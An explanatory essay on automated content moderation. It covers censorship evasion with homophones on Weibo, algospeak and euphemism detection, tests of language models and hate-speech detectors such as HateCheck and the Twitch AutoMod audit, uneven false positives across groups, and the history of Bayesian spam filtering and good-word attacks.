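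Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, censored posts through keyword matching and human review. Many Chinese characters share a sound, so users can replace a censored word with characters that sound like it but mean something else, or nothing at all. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) measured what these substitutions achieve and what it would take to stop them. The researchers wrote a program that chose replacements at random from the 20 highest-scoring candidates, so that censors couldn't rely on adding one predictable replacement to their keyword list.

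Researchers selected 608 posts that Weibo had previously censored and submitted two versions of each from new accounts. They checked every minute for 48 hours after posting to see which versions were still visible.

| | Original wording | With homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Posts submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Posts that became visible | 552 | 576 |
| Posts that Weibo removed while the account stayed active | 31 | 177 |
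| Posts no longer visible after 48 hours, for any reason | 226 | 239 |
| Average time before removal, accounts still active | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |

The homophones delayed the posts' disappearance but didn't prevent it, since about as many homophone posts as original posts had disappeared after two days. The threefold difference in time is also less reliable than it looks, because it covers only posts that disappeared while the account that posted them was still active. It leaves out 195 of the 226 original posts that disappeared, which were lost because Weibo blocked or froze the account.

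Three native Chinese speakers read each of the 608 altered posts, and for 605 of them, at least two of the three had no difficulty understanding the post. However, the researchers had told the readers that some words were homophones, and readers guessed every original keyword in only 30% of readings. The writer only needs readers to follow the gist of a post, which they can do without decoding each word.

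If the censors had added the homophones to the keyword list, they would have flagged far too many ordinary posts. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues counted how often homophones appeared in 11.7 million ordinary posts. Scaled up to Weibo's 100 million posts a day, the average was about 47,000 false alarms per censored keyword, or nearly 20 million for all 422 keywords in the study. That total equals a fifth of all daily posts, but it is a rough figure because it counts a post again for each keyword it matches and uses an average homophone for each keyword instead of all 20. At 50 posts a minute, a person would need more than 15 hours to review one day's false alarms for one keyword, so all 422 would need over 800 people working eight-hour shifts.

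### Codes that harmless people use

Activists avoiding a censor use coded language for harmless purposes, and so do other people. In *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, Fillies and Paschke (2024) worked with terms that Steen and colleagues had gathered from social media and checked in interviews with 19 TikTok creators. Some of the terms stand for suicide, pornography or Nazis, and others for lesbians, autism, Black people or the LGBT community. Fillies and Paschke point out that sex educators also use algospeak for legitimate reasons.

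Creators do this because they believe a platform will hide or remove videos containing certain words. A column in a student newspaper, the Archer Oracle, describes how Kahlil Greene, who makes educational videos about race, used algospeak while quoting Martin Luther King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail". The column presents the suppression of such videos as a rumour, and it may be one, but a rumoured word list can change how people write just as a real one does.

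A coded word is weak evidence of harm because harmless people use it too. If a moderator adds "unalive" to the list, the filter will flag people who are grieving or asking for help along with people who encourage suicide. Many of the people flagged will then switch to another term. Harmless use also makes abusers harder to detect, since a code that only abusers used would be a very good addition to the list.

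### Inferring a code word's meaning from its neighbours

A reader who has never heard methamphetamine called "ice" can still guess that something is odd about a complaint that vendors' ice isn't as pure as they claim, because few people worry about the purity of frozen water. Euphemism detection automates this kind of guess.

Zhu and colleagues' method starts with a list of plain terms, such as the formal names of drugs, and a large collection of posts from the community being studied. The program finds sentences that contain one of the drug names and blanks out the name. It then discards sentences that reveal little about the missing word, such as "Why is it so hard to find ___?", and keeps those that clearly point to a drug, such as one about six overdoses in seven hours. A language model trained to fill in blanks proposes words for the remaining sentences. Ordinary-looking words that keep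 fitting the blanks are candidate euphemisms, and a second program tries to identify which drug each one stands for.

Earlier systems usually gave each word a single numerical representation based on all its uses. This works for "ammo", which has one meaning, but fails for "ice", because sentences about frozen water far outnumber those about drugs and dominate the representation. Zhu's team avoided this problem by examining each sentence separately.

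At best, eight or nine of the program's top 20 candidates were known euphemisms, an accuracy of 40–45%. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the researchers found that some of the other candidates were real euphemisms missing from their answer key. That is accurate enough to give a moderator a short list to check, but not nearly accurate enough to add words to a blocklist automatically.

Even a correct candidate may not belong on the list. After the program finds that "pot" can mean marijuana, the moderator still has to tell drug deals from recipes. The program also needs enough posts containing the new word to learn from, so a community can use a code for some time before the program detects it. The method works best for keeping moderators, or the developers of a contextual classifier, informed about new slang.

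### How well language models read coded language

Language models can skip much of this procedure because they have already learned a lot of slang. Fillies and Paschke asked GPT-4 to decode the TikTok terms, and it got 79.4% right. It decoded all 17 words with altered spelling, but only 13 of 21 emoji. When the researchers supplied an example sentence for each term it had missed, its overall accuracy rose to 98.5%.

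Those results probably overstate how well GPT-4 would interpret new codes. The prompts told GPT-4 what kind of change to look for, and the researchers refined them until the model got more than half of the terms in each category right. The terms also dated from 2022 and had appeared in the press, so GPT-4 may have learned them from articles that explained them.

The models did much worse in the COVID-19 experiment, which tested codes they couldn't have learned. Fillies and colleagues estimated how many words had to be replaced before a model missed half the false statements. For code words, the figure was between 1.7 and 2.7 for six of the seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were the easiest to mislead, so a newer or larger model wasn't necessarily safer.

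The experiment may understate the models' ability, because a human researcher invented the substitutions and no community had agreed on what they meant. Human readers might not have understood them either. GPT-4o-mini recovered the original word only about 40% of the time after a single code-word replacement. Someone who wants to reach a large audience can't use a code that nobody understands, and Fillies and colleagues describe this trade-off as the main limit on algospeak. They didn't test human readers, so the experiment can't show where that limit lies.

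*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,400 real TikTok captions and 600 real posts from Bluesky, another social network, all written between October 2025 and May 2026. Two annotators marked every coded expression, and 44.8% of the posts contained at least one. The researchers then asked three language models to find these expressions, with and without a description of 11 ways people encode meaning.

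| Model | Accuracy without the description | Accuracy with it | Share of coded expressions found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 59% |

The description helped every model, but only GPT-5.4 improved much. A narrower description, based on a study of Chinese coded names, reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy to 76.6%, so an incomplete explanation can be worse than none. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremists' in-group language, cites a related finding by Mendelsohn and colleagues. They asked a model about dogwhistles, phrases with a hidden meaning for a particular audience, and got better answers when the prompt defined the term.

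Even with an accuracy of 84%, most of the model's flags would be false alarms on a platform where coded language is rare. The published averages imply that GPT-5.4, with the description, caught about 77% of the posts that contained coded language and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. If 1% of a platform's posts contained coded language, only about 7% of the model's flags would be correct. Many of the correctly flagged posts would still be harmless, because Firoozfar's team asked whether posts were coded, not whether they were harmful.

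The choice of model also affects the balance between recall and precision. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested several models on coded Chinese reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance of the two. A builder with few reviewers might prefer Qwen, and one looking for threats might prefer Gemini.

Some codes can't be recognized without local knowledge. In certain French online communities, "Suédois" (Swedes) is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *ToxiFrench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini read a post about the cost of "teachers and Swedes" as a simple comparison of prices. An annotator who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake. A short glossary in the prompt could fix that error, but someone would have to keep it up to date, just as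 they would a word list. Unlike a word list, the model can still consider whether a post is about actual Swedes.

### A test for new variants

A test of a word list needs variants that weren't used to build the list, because testing it on the ones that were shows only that its owner typed them in correctly. Firoozfar and colleagues set a good example in their test of two simple trained classifiers. They put all the posts connected with a given source keyword in either the training set or the test set, so that no keyword appeared in both. The classifiers reached an accuracy of about 68%, not far above the 55% that a program would get by answering "not coded" every time.

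For respelling, the owner can ask someone who hasn't seen the conversion rules to alter listed words in each of the usual ways and put them into realistic messages. For coded language, the test messages should contain terms that moderators or users have recently reported but nobody has added to the list. The list will catch almost none of these messages, except those that also contain a listed word, and its recall will be just as low when the next code word appears.

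Recall needs a separate figure for each type of variant, because readers couldn't tell from a single average that a list caught every swapped digit but missed every code word. With 100 messages of each type and recall of about 60%, the 95% margin of error is roughly plus or minus ten percentage points. A sample of that size is large enough to distinguish 60% recall from 90%, but not from 65%.

The owner should then repeat the dry run on ordinary traffic with the same settings. It helps to add some awkward cases, such as place names, surnames, room numbers and messages in every language that users write in. Without this check, the owner could easily improve the recall score by loosening the matching until it flags everyone's messages.

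To measure how quickly the list becomes outdated, the owner can freeze a copy and test it each month on newly discovered harmful messages. The messages must come from user reports or random samples, because testing the list on messages it flagged would give a recall of 100%. Suppose recall falls from 60% to 45% in three months. If it keeps falling at the same proportional rate, it will halve about every seven months. An owner who can tolerate a loss of five percentage points would need to update the list roughly once a month. Weekly updates, as the Chinese standard requires, would keep the loss to just over one point if each update fully caught up with the new variants.

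What the filter does with a match may affect this rate. When it blocks a message, the sender learns at once that the message contains a listed word and can try another spelling. If it flags the message silently, the sender may never find out. To test the effect, the list's owner could block messages for some listed words and silently flag them for others, then compare how quickly recall falls in the two groups.

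## Testing a word list for blindness to context

Even if nobody respelled a word or invented a code, a word list would still make two kinds of error. It would flag harmless messages that contain a listed word, such as a nurse's question about an overdose, a novelist's murder scene or a teacher's explanation of a slur. It would also miss harmful messages that don't contain one, such as "You won't live to see Friday", a threat made of words that nobody would list. Better normalisation can't fix either error, because the software has already matched every word correctly.

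Many of the false positives come from confusing use with mention. Someone who writes that bananas have a peel is using the word "bananas", while someone who writes that "bananas" has seven letters is only mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to counter-speech, replies that challenge hateful or false posts. Such replies often repeat part of the post. Across 1,826 pairs of post and reply, the longest shared run of text averaged 3.4 words, so a rule against a short phrase from the post will often match the reply as well.

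### Matched pairs for one word

A list's owner can test for both errors with matched pairs like Tuzhykov's, in which a harmful and a harmless message share most of their words. The eight pairs below test a list whose only entry is the whole word "kill".

| Setting | Harmful message | Harmless message | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom | I'm going to kill you after school. | My mum is going to kill me after school. | Both |
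| Quotation | I'll kill you if you tell anyone. | He wrote "I'll kill you if you tell anyone." How do I report him? | Both |
| Negation | Somebody should kill that referee. | Nobody should kill a referee over a penalty. | Both |
| Medicine | I need enough pills to kill her. | Are these enough pills to kill her? She's two and just swallowed them. | Both |
| Fiction | Meet me at nine and we'll kill the landlord. | In chapter nine they meet and kill the landlord. | Both |
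| No listed word | You won't live to see Friday. | That goldfish won't live to see Friday. | Neither |
| No listed word | I know where you sleep, and I'm bringing a knife. | I know where you're camping, and I'm bringing a bread knife. | Neither |
| No listed word | Pay up or your shop will burn. | Hurry up or your toast will burn. | Neither |

The list flags five of the eight harmful messages and five of the eight harmless ones, so its recall and false-positive rate are both 62.5%. It doesn't classify both messages correctly in any pair. Any word list must flag both messages or neither when they contain the same listed words, so it can't distinguish the harmful one from the harmless one.

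Adding "knife" to the list raises both recall and the false-positive rate to 75%. Replacing "kill" with "kill you" gets the idiom pair right but misses three threats that "kill" caught. An exception for "kill me" would also avoid flagging the joke about the angry mother, but it would let through "He's going to kill me tonight, please help", which a moderator would want to see. No list can separate the quotation pair, since the harmless message contains the entire harmful one.

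To learn how common each setting is, which pairs can't show, the owner can sort a sample of hits from the dry run by setting. On a gaming forum, nearly all the hits for "kill" may be about games. Some messages are impossible to label on their own. "Kill him when he comes through the door" is routine advice in a shooting game but alarming in a private message, so a test of such cases has to include the channel or the earlier messages.

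### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a much larger test of this kind for software that detects hate speech. It sorts 3,728 short messages into 29 functional tests. Each covers one thing a detector should be able to do, such as recognise a negation. Eighteen contain hateful messages and 11 contain harmless ones that resemble them. "I love immigrants", for example, is the harmless counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

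The team chose the functions from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Most messages come from templates that name seven groups in turn, so a tester can compare how a detector treats the same sentence about women, Muslims or disabled people. Five annotators labelled each message. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the message and every other message from its template.

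HateCheck reports a separate score for each function. The table shows the share of correct answers for Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, two commercial tools that the team tested in December 2020 and January 2021.

| Function | Example | Correct answer | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred | "I hate [group]." | Hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hate with a slur | "You are just a [slur] to me." | Hateful | 66.0% | 50.0% |
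| Reclaimed slur | A speaker proudly applies a slur to themselves | Harmless | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | Harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate quoted to denounce it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | Harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Praise | "I love [group]." | Harmless | 54.0% | 100.0% |

SiftNinja behaved much like a list of slurs. It caught half the hateful messages that contained a slur but only 8% of those that expressed hatred outright, and it wrongly flagged four in five reclaimed uses of slurs. Perspective recognised plain hatred almost every time but also flagged nearly every sentence that said a group did *not* deserve to die. Its overall accuracy of 76.6% obscures this failure and is not far above the 68.8% that a program would score by flagging every message in HateCheck.

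HateCheck's quotations may be harder to classify than most real ones. Perspective wrongly flagged 84% of them, but Gligorić and colleagues found that Perspective wrongly flagged only about 20% of expert-written replies to hate speech. The experts' replies usually repeated a few words of the original and then argued with it at some length, whereas HateCheck's messages repeat a whole hateful statement and add only a few words of condemnation.

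Trained models have improved quickly on HateCheck. According to *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 misclassified 94% of the messages that quote hate speech to denounce it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four newer language models in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless messages) above 95%, though one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still flagged 27 of the 173 quotations.

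A good score doesn't prove that a detector understands context. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that the detector lacks one particular weakness. Their test messages are also all short, self-contained and in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten more languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. Anyone who needs to test reclaimed words in another language has to write the messages with people who use those words.

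### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

The live-streaming site Twitch gives streamers a tool called AutoMod that holds suspicious chat messages until a moderator allows or rejects them. Twitch says AutoMod uses machine learning, and streamers can keep a separate list of blocked words. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod between December 2024 and January 2025 and found that it behaved much like a word list.

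The team set up its own streaming accounts, which nobody else was watching. One bot posted chat messages, another recorded those that appeared, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held and why. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the team created at least 30 accounts. For the main test, the team set all four of AutoMod's discrimination filters to their strictest setting and sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets.

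| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Messages that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written statements, with hate that is mostly implicit | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real Twitter posts, with hate that is implicit | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

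AutoMod let through 94% of the hateful messages in the Implicit Hate Corpus. It caught far more of the hate in DynaHate, but that result is arguably worse because it flagged hateful and harmless messages at the same rate. The one-word list did the same on the matched pairs. DynaHate is an unusually hard test, but AutoMod also missed 81% of the SBIC posts that every annotator had found offensive.

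Most of this hate was recognisable from the text alone. The team gave seven general-purpose language models Twitch's community guidelines and a sample of 10,000 messages, half of them hateful. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, compared with 24% for AutoMod.

To find out what AutoMod was responding to, the team took 110 hateful SBIC posts it had missed, none of which contained a slur. They replaced the name of each targeted group with a slur for that group and changed nothing else. AutoMod then caught all 110.

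They also tested AutoMod on harmless messages. They picked 20 sensitive words and phrases that weren't slurs and asked GPT-4o to use each in ten educational, supportive or neutral messages. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. One test message said that all LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically. Another called ISIS a terrorist organisation and said people should learn about its dangers.

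Neither experiment would be conclusive alone. A slur makes a hateful message worse, so a filter that understood context but acted only on extreme cases could also have missed the original posts and caught the altered ones. But such a filter would have let the educational messages through. Whatever technology AutoMod uses, it behaved like a word list. Its decision changed when a word changed but the hateful meaning didn't, and it hardly ever changed when the meaning became harmless but the sensitive phrase stayed.

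Other results fit this explanation. A language model that checked AutoMod's misses found no swear words in 89.8% of them. About 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages that AutoMod flagged contained profanity. Surrounding messages made no difference. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful posts when the team sent them on their own, and the same 35 when the team mixed in 100 harmless posts.

Going from the medium setting to the strictest raised recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus only from 6.3% to 6.4%, but it raised the share of educational messages flagged by nine percentage points. A streamer who turned the filter up in response to abuse would mostly have blocked more harmless messages.

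The team chose phrases likely to trigger AutoMod, and GPT-4o's sentences may not sound like real viewers, so the 89.5% figure doesn't measure how often AutoMod flags harmless messages in an ordinary chat. A moderator can release a message that AutoMod holds, but the live conversation may have moved on by then.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

A word list applies the same rule to everyone, but some people use the listed words more often than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) measured the effect of a real list on C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models. C4's creators had removed every page that contained any word from a blocklist originally made to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

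The researchers used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each page was written in. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Nobody checked how many of the pages were really offensive, so these figures are not false-positive rates. But the list included a spelling of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

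In the same study, researchers grouped 100,000 removed pages by subject. Only about 31% were in largely sexual groups, and other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample, the researchers judged 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore roughly what the list was meant to remove, but the mistakes included pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

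People can also trigger a trained filter by naming their own identity. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). In one test, they gave Google's service 400 messages about Jewish people, half of them harmless. It flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless messages.

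The team also swapped the names of groups within otherwise identical sentences. Using "gay" instead of its majority counterpart raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people, however, usually scored slightly lower than "white".

Swapping group names in the same sentence is a fairer comparison than counting each group's false positives, because the groups' messages may differ in difficulty. Wang and Song found that one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless messages about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When only the group name changed, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 wrongly flagged messages about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. These mistakes still matter to the people who use those words,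 but they come more from how the model handles slurs than from how it handles any mention of Black people.

Reclaimed slurs remain difficult even for systems that consider context. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Their agreement with annotators from the communities concerned was close to chance, and it was worst for the n-word. WildGuard, a system built for moderating conversations with AI models, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The gap may be partly due to missing information, because the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, and a filter usually can't tell that from a post.

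Lists can also protect groups unevenly, because a group gets more protection if its abusers favour one notorious word. Some of the messages in the Twitch audit vanished before they reached AutoMod. They included nearly 800 instances of the n-word, so Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch runs an earlier blocklist. With AutoMod's race and religion filter switched off, this earlier stage accounted for 37.4% of the recall on hate against Black people, but only 6.1% for Jewish people and 8.6% for Muslims.

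### The case for a predictable rule

Some people prefer word rules even when they know another method works better. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compared written rules with instructions to a language model. One participant admitted the language model caught more but said, "I like rules more because I know what's going into them." Rules also let a community's moderators tell members in advance what they will remove. Predictability matters most when a filter acts in public. A creator in *Promptimizer* (2025) was relaxed about a filter for private reading but wanted one that removed comments to be "pretty precise".

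Evidence on trained models gives this defence some support. Wang and Song found that one model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. A rule against "can't stand" would at least have treated both sentences the same way.

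The AutoMod audit doesn't directly refute the defence, because these users want a different kind of rule. AutoMod highlights the suspect part of each message it holds, but streamers can't look up in advance what will trigger it. It makes the same mistakes as a word list without being as predictable. With their own list, streamers could check beforehand whether it would block a message about LGBTQ people.

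A user who knows which words trigger a filter may still not know which messages it will catch. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss*, a disabled Twitch user found that a preset filter removed words he didn't consider offensive. Another participant entered keywords from a comment that a pornographic account kept posting, but the account still got through. Editing the list helps only a little because, as *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) points out, a word is either on it or off it. A streamer who deletes "gay" to allow supportive messages also allows every insult that only that entry blocked. Twitch's policy permits some sensitive words when the speaker clearly means them to be empowering or affectionate, but a word list can't detect that intent.

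The case for a word list is strongest when the word itself is what someone wants to avoid. A person who never wants to see a particular slur, even in a quotation, can block it without any false positives, because every message that contains it is unwanted. A list of swear words would help less if a streamer wants to keep hate out of a chat, because about nine out of ten of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed contained no swear word.

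## Replacing rules with learned weights: spam filtering

The first spam filters were keyword tripwires. Their makers assumed that words like "Viagra", "FREE Offer" and "unsubscribe" appeared only in spam, but legitimate email contained them too, according to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003). Spammers soon learned to write "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe" instead.

Microsoft shipped 58 keyword patterns with Outlook 2000. One matched any email whose body contained ",000", "!!" and "$". *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) tested the patterns on 1,099 emails that one of its authors had received, 481 of which were spam. The patterns caught 53% of the spam, and 95% of the emails they flagged were spam.

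A single word did better on another person's mail. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham found that the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. He had about 4,000 spam emails and 4,000 wanted ones, so at those rates the rule would catch about 3,190 spam emails and flag 48 wanted ones, a precision of 98.5%. Much of that precision comes from the fact that about half of the emails were spam. If only one email in 10,000 were spam, the same rule would have a precision of about 0.7%, close to that of the invented list in the worked example.

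Even so, a false-positive rate of 1.2% was too high for Graham, who thought that for most people losing a legitimate email was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. He spent six months writing more rules, but the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more of his legitimate mail.

### The first filters that learned from examples

Two groups had published an alternative in 1998. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) objected that hand-written rules give only a yes or no, with no measure of confidence, and that users have to keep adjusting them as spam changes. They instead trained a program on emails that people had already sorted, to estimate how likely a new email was to be junk. The program used Bayes' theorem, the source of the precision formula, so people call such filters Bayesian.

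Sahami's team trained a filter on a year of one person's email and tested it on the following week's. It caught 36 of 45 junk emails and misfiled three of 177 legitimate ones. Two of the three were news stories about hype in the search-engine business. The third was a junk email that someone had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam", so this filter, too, could mistake a message about spam for spam.

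The other 1998 filter, by Pantel and Lin, caught 92% of spam with a false-positive rate of 1.16%. Graham learned of both papers only after publishing his essay. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), he suggested that Pantel and Lin's filter did worse than his because they had trained it on only 160 spam emails and 466 others, and especially because they had ignored the message headers, which record an email's sender and route.

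Androutsopoulos and colleagues also tested a Bayesian filter on the emails they had used to test Outlook's patterns. At a setting that treated blocking a legitimate email as nine times as bad as missing a spam, their best version caught 76% of the spam and wrongly flagged about six of the 618 legitimate emails. Outlook's patterns had caught 53% of the spam and wrongly flagged 13 legitimate emails.

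### Graham's algorithm

Graham's program has four steps.

1. It splits every email in the two collections into words, including the headers and the formatting code, and counts how often each word occurs in spam and in wanted mail.
2. It gives each word a spam probability, *p* = *s* ÷ (*s* + 2*h*). Here *s* is the word's count in spam divided by the number of spam emails, and *h* is its count in wanted mail divided by the number of wanted emails.
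3. When a new email arrives, the program picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from a neutral 0.5.
4. It combines those probabilities into one for the whole email and treats the email as spam if the result is above 0.9.

Suppose a word occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam emails and ten times in 4,000 wanted ones. Then *s* is 0.05, 2*h* is 0.005 and *p* is about 0.91. Graham included the 2 to make false positives less likely; without it, *p* would be about 0.95. He also kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, ignored very rare words, and assigned a probability of 0.4 to words the program had never seen.

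The formula for the fourth step is:

*P* = product(*p*) ÷ (product(*p*) + product(1 − *p*))

In Graham's mail, "sex" had a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. An email might contain both words, a colleague's name with a probability of 0.05, and no other telling words. The product of the three probabilities is 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.05, or 0.048015. The product of their complements is 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.000285. *P* is therefore 0.048015 ÷ (0.048015 + 0.000285), or about 0.994, and the email goes to the spam folder.

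The colleague's name made that email look less like spam, but not enough to keep it from being filtered. The next table shows the results for other combinations, and what a keyword list containing "sex" and "sexy" would do.

| Telling words in the email | *P* | Learned filter | Keyword list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sex", "sexy" | 0.9997 | Spam | Flagged |
| "sex", "sexy", one innocent word at 0.05 | 0.994 | Spam | Flagged |
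| "sex", "sexy", two innocent words at 0.05 | 0.899 | Inbox | Flagged |
| "sex", one innocent word at 0.05 | 0.63 | Inbox | Flagged |

A word with a spam probability of 0.97 multiplies the odds of spam by about 32, one at 0.99 multiplies them by 99, and one at 0.05 divides them by 19. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each word has a positive or negative weight, and the filter compares the total with a threshold. A keyword tripwire is the special case in which every listed word has a weight above the threshold and no word has a negative weight.

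Rules can make exceptions, but only crude ones. In Graham's earlier software, a user could list words such as "Lisp", a programming language he often wrote about, and any email containing one went straight to the inbox. This had the same flaw as a rule that blocked suspicious words, because a single word decided the outcome regardless of what else the email contained. The Bayesian filter found the same innocent words on its own, along with many he hadn't thought of.

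The filter also found suspicious words that nobody would have put on a list. "ff0000", the code for bright red text on a web page, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. Respelling could even make a word more suspicious, because an obscenity with a zero in place of an "o" hardly ever appears in legitimate mail. But such a spelling has to appear in the filter's training mail a few times first. Until then it has the default spam probability of 0.4, which is too close to neutral to matter much.

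Graham's formula treats words as independent evidence, although "sex" and "sexy" tend to appear together, so it exaggerates the evidence when they do. Few of his emails scored near the middle of the range, and a score of 0.994 doesn't mean that 994 in 1,000 such emails are spam.

The formula also assumes that spam and wanted mail are equally common. Graham made this assumption because the proportion of spam in his mail varied from hour to hour, and it did little harm for email. If only 1 in 10,000 messages were spam, the correct calculation would divide the odds by 9,999, and the email that scored 0.994 would have only about a 1.7% probability of being spam.

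### Graham's results and the 2003 revision

Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than five spams in 1,000 and produced no false positives in about 4,000 legitimate emails. Zero in 4,000 is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.075%, by the 3 ÷ *n* rule of thumb. By January 2003 he had counted five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate emails, or 0.06%, and he didn't trust that figure either, because the sample was so small.

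These results come from one person's mail, and Graham worried that it was unusually easy to sort. He wrote a lot about programming, and much of his spam came from companies that made little effort to disguise it.

The 2003 version treated a word differently depending on where it appeared. "Free" had a spam probability of about 98% in the subject line but only 65% in the body, whereas the old version had given it 76% everywhere. The program also distinguished capitals from lowercase letters and counted exclamation marks, which increased its vocabulary from about 23,000 words to 187,000. If "FREE!!!" in a subject line wasn't in its vocabulary, the program looked up less specific versions, such as "free!" or plain "free".

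In the month to 10 January 2003, Graham's filter let through four of about 1,750 spams. Two used words common in his own mail, and one was a short, neutral note with a link to a pornographic site. The filter also produced three false positives. Two were newsletters from companies he had bought things from, and the third was an email from someone in Egypt, written entirely in capitals. The old version wouldn't have flagged that email, but the new one distinguished capitals from lowercase, so it counted one habit of the writer as separate evidence in every word.

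### Padding spam with innocent words

Spammers can add innocent words to try to offset the suspicious ones. Graham expected this in *Plan for Spam FAQ* but thought it would fail, because neutral words would rarely be among the 15 most telling, and strongly innocent words, such as friends' nicknames, would differ for every recipient.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would have to add to a blocked email to get it through. They trained a Bayesian filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 emails that Hotmail volunteers had labeled as spam or legitimate. Both filters give words weights, but the maximum-entropy filter's weights are set to separate the two groups as well as possible. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

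| Source of the added words | Bayesian filter | Maximum-entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Made emails look more like spam | Made emails look more like spam |
| Common English words | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| Words chosen by sending test emails to the filter | 29–59 | 9–20 |

Adding random words backfired because spammers had already used them so much that the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Choosing words by testing worked far better, but finding the best lists took more than 60,000 test emails. Lowd and Meek considered that number reasonable for someone who wanted to send ten million spams, but too high for someone attacking a system with 1,000 accounts.

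Before the attack, the maximum-entropy filter was more accurate than the other filter, missing 31% less spam at the same false-positive rate. It was also easier to defeat by testing because it relied heavily on a few words with large weights. A builder who compares filters only on ordinary mail would choose it without discovering this weakness.

The experiment doesn't quite refute Graham, because all users shared one filter, so a word that worked against it would work on everyone. Each Hotmail user had labelled too few emails for Lowd and Meek to train separate filters. They also set the false-positive rate at 10%, far above anything Graham would have accepted, though some of the false positives were emails that users had labelled wrongly. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were even easier to defeat.

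Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, frequent retraining. They added up to 100 words from a list of 1,000 to each spam. The Bayesian filter then blocked 63% or 87% less spam, depending on how they had compiled the list, and the other filter blocked over 99% less. After they retrained the filters on 5,000 emails that included padded spam, both blocked about as much padded spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before the attack.

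The padding in the final test came from the same list as the padding in the retraining emails, so the filters had already been trained on words from it. Spammers could start again by compiling a new list. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Providers still have to keep up with spammers, as a word list's owner does by adding new spellings, but their updates come from users' reports.

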